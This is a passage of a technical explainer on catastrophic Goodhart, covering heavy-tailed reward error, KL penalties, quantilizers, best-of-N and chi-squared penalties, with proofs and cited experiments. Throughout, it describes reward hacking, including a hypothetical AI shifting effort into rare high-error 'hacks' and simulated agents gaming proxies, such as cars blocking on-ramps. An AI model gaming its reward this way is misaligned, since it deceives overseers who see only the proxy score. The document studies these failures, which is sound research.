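# Heavy-tailed reward error and whether test environments can reveal catastrophic Goodhart

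## Proxy rewards, error tails and limited optimisation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It matters for AI because developers train systems to raise a numerical score, the reward, that almost never captures exactly what the developers want. With enough optimisation, a system may find ways to score well that nobody intended.

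How bad this gets depends a good deal on how rare very large errors in the score are. If they are extremely rare, hard optimisation can still deliver more of what the developers wanted. But if they are merely uncommon, the score can rise without limit while the developers get no more of what they wanted than they had at the start. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) named this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" in their paper *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

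### True reward, proxy reward and error

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates Goodhart's law with someone who drafts basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team will probably beat a randomly chosen one. But it will play worse than the players' heights suggest, because choosing the tallest candidates partly means choosing people whose height overstates their ability.

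The example has three quantities in it. The true reward, V, is what the designer wants, here how well someone plays. The proxy reward, U, is the score that actually drives the choice, here an estimate of ability from height. The reward error, X, is the gap between them:

U = V + X

The equation holds without any assumptions, because X is defined as U minus V. We need assumptions only to say how X behaves, for instance that it is independent of V.

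In language models the proxy is usually a second neural network. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a case from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The standard statistical model says that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

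1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

and training looks for the scores U that make the recorded choices most likely. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high U, a procedure known by the initials RLHF.

Human comparisons can introduce error into the reward model. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and this one comparison doesn't show which of these qualities made the rater prefer it. If the model learns to reward the tone, a wrong answer in the same tone will have a high U and a low V. Raters also disagree with each other, make mistakes, and see only a tiny part of what the language model could write.

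### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the chance of a large value shrinks as the value grows. The usual test compares it with an exponential. The error X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. It is light-tailed if that chance shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. The Gaussian and exponential distributions are both light-tailed, though the exponential sits on the border. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed because its chance of exceeding x falls like x to the power −α. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail.

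| Chance of exceeding | Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (minimum 1, tail index 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0067 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.001 |
| 100 | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000001 |

The exponential and the Pareto have nearly the same probability of exceeding 5, but their probabilities of exceeding 100 differ by a factor of more than 10³⁷. They are hard to tell apart in a small sample, because the largest of a thousand draws is typically about 7 for the exponential and 11 for this Pareto. With a million draws, the figures are about 14 and 113.

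Many distributions lie between these examples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a family in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. Setting θ = 2 gives tails like the Gaussian's, θ = 1 gives tails like the exponential's, and θ < 1 allows heavy tails. Power laws such as the Pareto have even heavier tails and fall outside the family for every θ.

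The shape of the tail affects what a very high score implies. Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal spread. An output with U = 10 has, on average, a V of 5 and an X of 5, so selecting for high U gets more of both. If X instead has the Pareto tail from the table and V is unchanged, an output with U = 100 almost certainly scored that high because of one huge error, since a huge V is much less likely. Kwa and colleagues explain that a large sum of heavy-tailed quantities most likely comes from one extreme value, not from two moderately large ones.

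Strictly speaking, no real reward model has a heavy tail. A language model accepts a limited length of text, so it has finitely many possible inputs and its reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. That seems reasonable, but it makes the size of the range matter in real systems, as well as the shape of the distribution.

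### Three ways of limiting optimisation

Developers rarely let a system optimise U without constraint. They start from a base policy, π0, whose behaviour they more or less trust, and limit how far the new policy π can move from it. For a language model, π0 is typically the model before training on the reward.

The usual limit in RLHF is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

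D(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π0(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then maximises

E_π[U] − β · D(π‖π0)

where E_π[U] is the average proxy reward under the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective, when one exists, gives each output a probability proportional to π0(x) · e^(U(x)/β). Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a fixed target.

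KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. Suppose the base policy produces an output one time in a million, and training raises that to one time in a hundred. The output is now ten thousand times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the policy behaves as before the other 99% of the time. The proofs about KL penalties depend on how much proxy reward a policy can gain for such small increases in divergence.

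A quantilizer limits optimisation differently. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward. Apart from a small adjustment for actions exactly at the cut-off, the probability of action a is

π0(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a base policy that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximiser. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches full maximisation. Quantilization is attractive because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*),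 and a guarantee about expected cost follows from this cap.

The KL penalty and the quantilizer are related through the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from the KL divergence at order 1 to the logarithm of the largest ratio π(x)/π0(x) at order infinity. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that penalising the largest ratio produces a quantilizer. The KL penalty depends on the average change in log-probability, while a quantilizer limits how many times more likely any single output can become. The increase described above for the one-in-a-million output would add little to the KL penalty, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not produce it, because it can raise that output's probability to one in ten thousand at most.

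Best-of-N needs no training. The developer draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item and so pays too much. Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the base policy, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If no two outputs tie, the KL divergence from the base policy is log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 100 that is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for a quantilizer that takes the top 1%.

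Quantilizers and best-of-N use only the ranking of outputs, so squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 changes nothing as long as the order stays the same. The KL penalty uses the size of the scores, so there the same squeeze removes the heavy tail. This is sometimes an easy fix, but Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. Capping that agent's reward introduces a new error because it removes the incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

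### Two meanings of collapse

Suppose a base policy has an average true reward of 10. Light optimisation raises it to 14, but harder optimisation lowers it to 12. Khalaf and colleagues already call this reward hacking, because true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising. But the optimised policy is still better than the base policy, so calling this a collapse would be an exaggeration.

Two worse outcomes count as catastrophic. True reward can fall back to 10, erasing all the gain over the base policy, or it can end below 10, leaving the developers worse off than if they had not optimised. Catastrophic Goodhart covers both, because it means that proxy reward grows without limit while expected true reward ends no higher than under the base policy. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues on heavy tails and KL divergence put final true reward no higher than the base level, without assuming that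 error is independent of true reward. A separate theorem of theirs does assume independence and concerns a designer who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is heavy enough, average true reward then returns to the base level as the threshold rises. It could end below that level only if error depended on true reward, because when the two are independent, a higher true reward always helps an output clear the threshold.

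The word "catastrophic" in "catastrophic Goodhart" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while learning a new one, and was not meant to suggest the end of the world. Still, a company that relies on this training to make a model safe would have a model that scores excellently but is no safer than before.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for policies that end with lower true reward than the base policy, and they found such policies in all five environments they tested. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. True reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In a language-model experiment,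 it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Such falls suggest that the proxy's error is correlated with low true reward, a case the theorem about independent error does not cover.

Papers on Goodhart's law use "strong" in different senses, which can mislead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "strong" when U and V become negatively correlated among the top-scored options. That can happen while true reward is falling from a peak but still above its starting level. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, formally define "strong" as the case where average true reward goes to the lowest value it can take. Under that definition, a return to the base level usually counts as "weak".

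### What a test has to record

The proxy reward U rises in all of these cases, so a graph of U cannot distinguish success from collapse. To test for over-optimisation, the experimenter needs to record a true reward, without optimising it, for both the base policy and the optimised one.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a small gridworld with goal tiles worth 0.9, empty tiles worth 0.1, and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. After a million steps, a standard learning agent was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent reached a similar displayed reward but a much higher true one, so anyone who saw only the displayed rewards would have rated the two agents about equal.

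Keeping V out of the optimisation is difficult. An experimenter who uses V to decide when to stop training, or which β to report, is optimising with V, and the results then show what is possible with access to V. For language models, there is often no V to record. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, a common arrangement. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Such an experiment measures the gap between two reward models and cannot detect errors that both share.

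A test may fail to reveal catastrophic Goodhart even if it records V perfectly. The largest error in the gridworld is 1, on the corrupt tile. The grid can show an agent choosing a bad option over a good one, but it cannot show what a heavy tail would do because its proxy reward is bounded. A language-model test with a thousand samples may never include the rare outputs where a heavy tail would differ from a light one. A test that finds no collapse is therefore informative only if it could have found one, which depends on an error tail that most experimenters neither set nor measure. It is an open question how many existing experiments and benchmarks could find a collapse, and how a designer could build one that would.

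## Proofs about optimisation with a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any given increase in its average with a KL divergence as close to zero as one wants. High scores can therefore incur almost none of the KL penalty meant to limit them. With a light tail, larger increases need larger divergences.

### Theorem 1: large gains at almost no cost

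Let Q be a heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. By Theorem 1, for any number M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

The proof constructs P. Shift the scores so that Q has mean zero, then pick a target gain c and a threshold t larger than c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor. Shrink the probabilities of all other scores by a common factor to make room. The mean then rises by

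(c/t − P(U > t)) · (E[U | U > t] − E[U | U ≤ t])

where the probabilities and averages are those under Q. The second bracket is larger than t, because scores above t average more than t and the rest average less than zero. So the mean rises by more than c − t · P(U > t). For any distribution with a finite mean, t · P(U > t) goes to zero as t grows, which leaves a rise of at least about c.

For the cost, note that the ratio of P to Q takes only two values, one above t and one below. The KL divergence therefore has two terms:

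(1 − c/t) · log[ (1 − c/t) / P(U ≤ t) ] + (c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ]

The first term goes to zero, since 1 − c/t and P(U ≤ t) both approach 1. The second is less than (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)), and the proof uses the heavy tail only to show that this bound goes to zero. For any a > 0, a heavy-tailed P(U > t) exceeds e^(−a·t) once t is large enough, so the logarithm is less than a·t and the second term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the second term also goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence.

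For a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 3, the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³, which is one in a trillion at t = 10,000. Scores above that threshold average 15,000, so raising the chance to 0.001, which corresponds to c = 10, raises the mean by about 0.001 × 15,000 = 15. The resulting KL divergence is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. The table gives the same calculation at other thresholds, with an exponential distribution of mean 1 for comparison.

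| Threshold t | New probability above t | Pareto: rise in mean | Pareto: cost (nats) | Exponential: rise in mean | Exponential: cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.02 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10 |

For the Pareto, the KL divergence needed for the same gain falls as the threshold rises. For the exponential it doesn't, because log(1/P(U > t)) equals t, which cancels the t in c/t. Raising an exponential's mean by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats, which is less than this construction uses. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the minimum is 50 nats.

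The mean can even grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose tail index is also 3. They put probability t^(−0.8) above t and let t increase.

Researchers in finance had met the same problem earlier, when they looked for the worst expected loss over all models within a given KL divergence of a reference model. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) showed that if the reference model has a tail heavier than exponential, there are models with an infinite mean at arbitrarily small divergence from it. For example, a Pareto with tail index 1 has an infinite mean, yet its divergence from the Pareto above, which has index 3, is only 0.9 nats. Mixing 1% of it into the original gives a distribution that still has an infinite mean and is at most 0.009 nats away.

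The objective E_π[U] − β · D(π‖π0) has no maximum when U is heavy-tailed, and a developer can't fix this by raising β. Even with β = 100, the policy in the table's last row gains 15 and incurs a penalty of only 0.03.

### Theorems 2 and 3: why true reward barely moves

Theorem 2 covers light tails. If a quantity is light-tailed under Q, then any distribution within a bounded KL divergence of Q has a bounded mean for that quantity, and as the divergence goes to zero the mean can't rise above its value under Q. Kwa and colleagues prove this by finding the distribution that achieves a given mean at the lowest divergence, which turns out to be an exponential reweighting of Q. A standard inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, gives the result more directly. For any s > 0,

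E_P[V] ≤ ( D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(sV)] ) / s

If V has a light upper tail, E_Q[e^(sV)] is finite for some s > 0, so the right-hand side is a finite bound. If V has a heavy upper tail, E_Q[e^(sV)] is infinite for every s > 0, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

For a Gaussian V with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives a rise of at most σ · √(2D). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives bounds of this kind for trained policies, and attributes the square root to the tail of the reward under the base policy. In the example above, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its proxy reward by 15, but if V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, it can raise true reward by at most 0.2. At 0.0003 nats, the limit is about 0.02.

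These results are about distributions of scores, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 extends the results to this setting. It assumes that adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof starts with the distribution of finished texts. As in Theorem 1, it multiplies the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other text by another. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of scores, plus an average divergence among texts with the same score. The second term is zero because texts with equal scores get the same factor, so the divergence between the distributions of texts equals the divergence between the distributions of scores.

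We still need a policy that generates these texts. It can choose each token with the probability that token has in the new distribution, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities is the whole text's probability in the new distribution. The divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence between the distributions of texts, so the average per token can't exceed it.

Kwa and colleagues then combine the theorems to show that catastrophic Goodhart is possible when V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed enough to make U heavy-tailed. In this outcome, a sequence of policies has divergence going to zero and average proxy reward going to infinity, while average true reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

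If only the upper tail of true reward V is light, Theorem 2 limits how far V can rise but not how far it can fall. If the lower tail is light too, the same argument applied to −V rules out a large fall, so true reward ends up close to where it began. If the lower tail is heavy, true reward could fall a long way with almost no KL divergence.

In the worked example, the new policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy in 999 outputs out of 1,000. Someone who read 100 of its outputs would have about a 10% chance of seeing a strange one. A developer who looked at the proxy rewards would spot a strange output more easily, since a score above 10,000 stands out when the average is 1.5.

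### Theorem 4: when the penalty works

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the average true reward of the optimal policy under a KL penalty goes to infinity as β goes to zero. As printed, the theorem assumes that V and X are both light-tailed, that V has no upper bound, and that U has a continuous distribution.

The theorem also requires X and V to be independent, a condition that Kwa and colleagues give in their discussion but omit from the statement. Without this condition, the theorem is false. For example, if V is Gaussian and X = −2V, all the printed conditions hold, but the proxy is U = −V, so optimising it drives true reward towards minus infinity.

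Independence matters because of the factor e^(U/β) by which the optimal policy reweights outputs. Since U = V + X,

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

If V and X are independent under the base policy, their joint probability is also a product. The reweighted distribution then splits into one part that involves only V and another that involves only X. The part for V is exactly what the developer would have got by optimising V directly with the same β. As β falls, this part puts ever more weight on high values of V, so average true reward rises without limit. (The printed proof takes another route, through the median score, and its last step seems to assume the infinite limit it is meant to establish. The factorisation avoids this.)

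Error still makes optimisation less efficient, because some of the policy's KL divergence goes into raising X. Suppose V and X are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the mean of each by 10, with a divergence of 100 nats. Optimising V alone would reach the same true reward with 50 nats. If divergence is limited to 50 nats, the error reduces the gain in true reward from 10 to about 7.

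A second gap lies at the border between light and heavy tails. An exponential distribution counts as light-tailed, but E[e^(U/β)] is finite for an exponential U only if β is larger than the mean of U. For smaller β the objective has no maximum, just as with a heavy tail. In the table for Theorem 1, a gain of c under an exponential of mean 1 requires a KL divergence of about c nats, so when β is below 1, each extra unit of gain adds more to the objective than the penalty subtracts. The limit as β goes to zero is therefore undefined, because no optimal policy exists when β is small.

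Let the true reward V be exponential with mean 1 and the error X an independent exponential with mean 2. At β = 2.1 the optimal policy has an average V of 1.9 and an average X of 42. As β falls towards 2, the average X goes to infinity while the average V approaches 2. True reward nearly doubles, so this isn't catastrophic Goodhart, but almost all of the increase in measured reward is error. Theorem 4 holds if both tails are lighter than every exponential, as the Gaussian's is. Kwa and colleagues do impose a condition of this kind on the error in Theorem 6, which, like Theorem 5, is about selection by a score threshold.

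### Whether training would find these policies

The heavy-tail theorems prove that policies with tiny KL divergence and high proxy reward exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence both keep growing, in which case true reward might grow too.

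Ordinary training seems unlikely to reach the policy in the worked example. That policy makes one-in-a-trillion outputs a billion times more likely while leaving everything else nearly unchanged. To do this token by token, its next-token probabilities must reflect how likely the base policy is to finish each partial text with a score above 10,000. Training relies on sampled outputs, which may never include one of these rare ones. The reward models measured in the paper also looked light-tailed.

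Zhang and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that exploits the same weakness. It draws n scores, selects the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise selects one at random. For a family of heavy-tailed distributions whose tails are lighter than any power law, the average selected score grows without limit as n increases, while a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the scores stays bounded. Exploiting the weakness therefore doesn't require elaborate lookahead, although it still requires drawing and scoring n samples.

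Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect collapse in some common settings. The clearest case is a reward that saturates. Suppose training maximises

σ(E_π[U]) − β · D(π‖π0)

where σ is an increasing function that never exceeds 1. With a heavy tail, some policies bring the first term close to 1 with almost no divergence, so the objective can get as close to 1 as one wants. Any policy within 0.01 of that limit must have a penalty of at most 0.01. With β = 1 and a Gaussian V of standard deviation 1, it can raise true reward by at most 0.14. This is stronger than an existence result, because it applies to every near-optimal policy. But the function has to act on the average reward, which is unusual. If developers instead squash each output's score before averaging, they remove the heavy tail and the argument fails.

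A cap on KL divergence, or a β adjusted to hold the divergence near a target, is much more common. Theorem 2 then bounds average true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think will probably end near the base level. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it produces a hack (an output with a huge error), and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks increase the divergence, so under a cap the AI must either hack less often or lower the quality of its normal answers. Once hacks provide most of the proxy reward, lowering quality loses less of that reward than hacking less often.

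The Pareto example shows roughly how large this incentive is. If hacks stay at one output in 1,000, with a threshold of 10,000, and the policy uses slightly more divergence to make them more extreme, the proxy reward rises at a rate of about 5,000 per nat. If the policy has also raised the quality of its normal answers by two standard deviations of a Gaussian V with standard deviation 1, the last bit of that improvement raised the proxy reward at a rate of only about 0.5 per nat.

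That is a strong incentive, but not a proof. With a cap of 2 nats, a policy could use 1.9 on better answers and 0.1 on rare hacks, and its proxy reward could still be arbitrarily large. The theorems don't rule out this policy, so the case for collapse under a cap depends on which direction training pushes hardest.

Zhang and colleagues made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, then trained a small language model on it with a KL penalty. Quality, as measured by a stronger reward model not used in training, first rose and then collapsed. It collapsed as the policy moved further from the base policy, whereas the policies in Theorem 1 stay close to it. The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, but not that training found the policies described in the theorem.

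Some developers no longer use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs for reasoning that removed it and still succeeded, at least one of which used rewards computed by fixed rules. The failure of the KL penalty is irrelevant to such runs, and any protection has to come from the reward itself.

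### The chi-squared penalty

Theorem 1 works because KL divergence uses only the logarithm of π(x)/π0(x), so making an output a billion times as likely contributes a factor of only about 21. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[ π(x)/π0(x) ] − 1

For the policy that cost 0.02 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about one million.

A short calculation shows how this limits the error. Write w for the ratio π(x)/π0(x), which averages 1 under the base policy. Then

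E_π[X] − E_π0[X] = E_π0[ (w − 1) · (X − E_π0[X]) ] ≤ √( χ²(π‖π0) · Var_π0(X) )

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Var_π0(X) is the variance of the error under the base policy. For the Pareto error with tail index 3, the variance is 0.75, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise average error by at most 0.87. A rise of 15 would need a divergence of at least 300.

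Laidlaw and colleagues use the same step to bound true reward. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the base policy, assumed positive, and let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations there. Then

(rise in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (rise in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Suppose r = 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. If proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 of its own standard deviations. A developer who knew r could calculate this minimum without measuring V on the new policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where the bound can't guarantee any improvement, because its right-hand side isn't positive for any policy, even though some policy improves both rewards.

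Other researchers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that the chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the base policy's outputs carries over to a new policy. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) compare the KL penalty, which reweights outputs exponentially in the score, with the chi-squared penalty, which reweights them linearly and so gives extreme scores much less influence. Their guarantee assumes bounded true rewards.

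In practice, the difference between the chi-squared and KL penalties can be small. In a language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the median true reward at the best strength for each penalty was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The chi-squared runs also varied less. But the researchers did not deliberately make the reward error heavy-tailed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case where theory predicts the largest difference.

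The chi-squared bound is useful only if the error has finite variance, which for a Pareto tail requires a tail index above 2. With an index of 1.5, the construction from Theorem 1 works again. Putting probability 0.1 · t^(−0.75) above t keeps the chi-squared divergence near 0.01 while raising the average error by about 0.3 · t^0.25, which is 300 at t = 10¹².

Stricter penalties can handle heavier tails. A chi-squared penalty corresponds to the Rényi divergence of order 2, but a tail index of 1.5 requires an order above 3. A cap on the largest ratio, as in a quantilizer, requires only a finite mean. For the heavy tails lighter than any power law that Zhang and colleagues study, any order above 1 is enough. Kruse and colleagues warn that these kinds of tail are hard to distinguish with limited data, so a developer may not know which order is safe.

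Stricter penalties also limit gains in true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz calculation also holds with V in place of X, so a policy held to a chi-squared divergence of 1 can't raise average true reward by more than one standard deviation.

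## Proofs about choosing from the top-scored fraction

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. Taylor proved in 2016 that its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, even for kinds of harm the designer never thought of. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the error's tail. But the bound does not guarantee any benefit. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true reward, picking from an ever smaller top-scored fraction eventually gives no more true reward than the base policy.

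### The quantilizer guarantee

Let c(a) be the cost of action a, which may be zero or positive but never negative, and write π_q for the quantilizer. Since π_q(a) is at most π0(a)/q for every action,

E_πq[c] = Σ π_q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ π0(a) · c(a) / q = E_π0[c] / q

In MIRI's examples, picking from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base policy, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. If the base policy causes an accident once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000.

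Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher average proxy reward. Suppose a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. If only that action is costly, the strategy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base policy's. So a strategy that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must cap each action's probability at 1/q times its probability under the base policy. To get the most proxy reward under this cap, a strategy gives the top-scored actions as much probability as allowed until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

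Carey points out that some familiar ways of combining imitation with optimisation lack this guarantee. For example, an agent might maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human demonstrations. With a continuous range of actions, it would settle on a single action that has zero probability under the base policy, and the hidden cost of that action could be anything.

To get a guarantee about true reward, treat the error X as the cost. Suppose the proxy never underestimates true reward, so X is never negative, and suppose X averages k under the base policy. Since V = U − X,

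E_πq[V] ≥ E_πq[U] − k/q

Suppose U is exponential with mean 1 and k is 0.01. The top fraction q then has an average U of 1 + log(1/q). The base policy has a guaranteed true reward of 0.99. This guarantee rises to its maximum of 4.6 at q = 0.01, then drops to −2.1 at q = 0.001. For any proxy reward with a finite mean, the guarantee eventually falls as q shrinks, because k/q eventually grows faster than the average score of the top fraction. Full maximisation therefore never gives the best guarantee unless the base policy's average error is zero.

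### When quantilizing is worthwhile

The calculation above depends on the proxy erring in only one direction. Carey works out what happens otherwise, still assuming that the designer knows only a limit k on the average error under the base policy:

- If the proxy can underestimate true reward by at most c, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but the amount to subtract grows from k/q to k/q + c(1 − q)/q.
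- If the proxy can overestimate by at most c but underestimate by any amount, either imitating the base policy or maximising the proxy gives the best guarantee.
- If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

The last result holds because large errors can cancel out under the base policy. A huge overestimate on an action that the strategy chooses more often than the base policy does can offset a huge underestimate on one that it chooses less often. The base policy's average error then stays the same, but the strategy's true reward can be as low as you like.

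MIRI's announcement says that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose 1% of the base policy's actions do 1,000 units of good that the proxy misses, and another 1% do 1,000 units of harm, so the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could pick only harmful actions without violating the guarantee, because the base policy's expected harm is 10 units and the guarantee allows the quantilizer 100 times that.

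Gaussian and Student-t errors have no limit in either direction, so knowing their average isn't enough. A designer who knows the average size of the overestimates alone can still use the guarantee by treating them as the cost:

E_πq[X] ≤ E_π0[max(X, 0)] / q

Repeated decisions are another difficulty. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If each action does separate harm, the total expected harm is still at most ten times the base policy's. But if the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as writing a program whose lines are harmless individually, that limit no longer applies. Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the limit, but the agent must then choose the entire plan at once.

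A common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser to do the job for them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base policy rarely does. That seems right for a single decision, though it makes the choice of base policy very important. The cap also applies to good actions. If the base policy finds a working cancer treatment once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds one at most once in ten million.

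Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Carey built the quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat agents trained to maximise the proxy on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on pinball and on a task about driving a car up a hill.

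Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, so the result there tells us little about which tasks suit quantilizers in practice. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and from few examples, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. A researcher writing in the newsletter of the research nonprofit Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The wiki entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

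For single outputs from a language model, that is too pessimistic. A developer can draw 1,000 outputs, rank them by proxy reward and pick one at random from the top ten. An output with probability p under the base policy appears 1,000p times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. So no output becomes more than 100 times as likely, and the guarantee for q = 0.01 holds exactly. Drawing enough outputs becomes difficult when q is very small, or when each "output" is a long series of actions in the real world.

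### Theorems 5 and 6: raising the threshold

A quantilizer keeps the outputs that score at or above a threshold t, and a smaller q means a higher threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about the average true reward of these outputs, E[V | U ≥ t], as t goes to infinity. Both assume that V and X are independent under the base policy.

The results depend on how much a higher true reward helps an output clear the threshold. To clear a threshold t, an output with V = 1 needs an error of only t − 1, while one with V = 0 needs an error of t. If the error is Pareto with tail index 3, the output with V = 1 is 1.37 times as likely to clear a threshold of 10 but only 1.03 times as likely to clear a threshold of 100, so true reward hardly matters at high thresholds. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the advantage grows with the threshold, from a factor of 110 at 5 to about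 15,000 at 10.

Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. It requires V to have a finite mean and X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

where X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X. In other words, the sum of two errors is huge about as often as at least one of them is huge on its own. Pareto and log-normal distributions both qualify. The theorem also requires V to have a much lighter tail than X:

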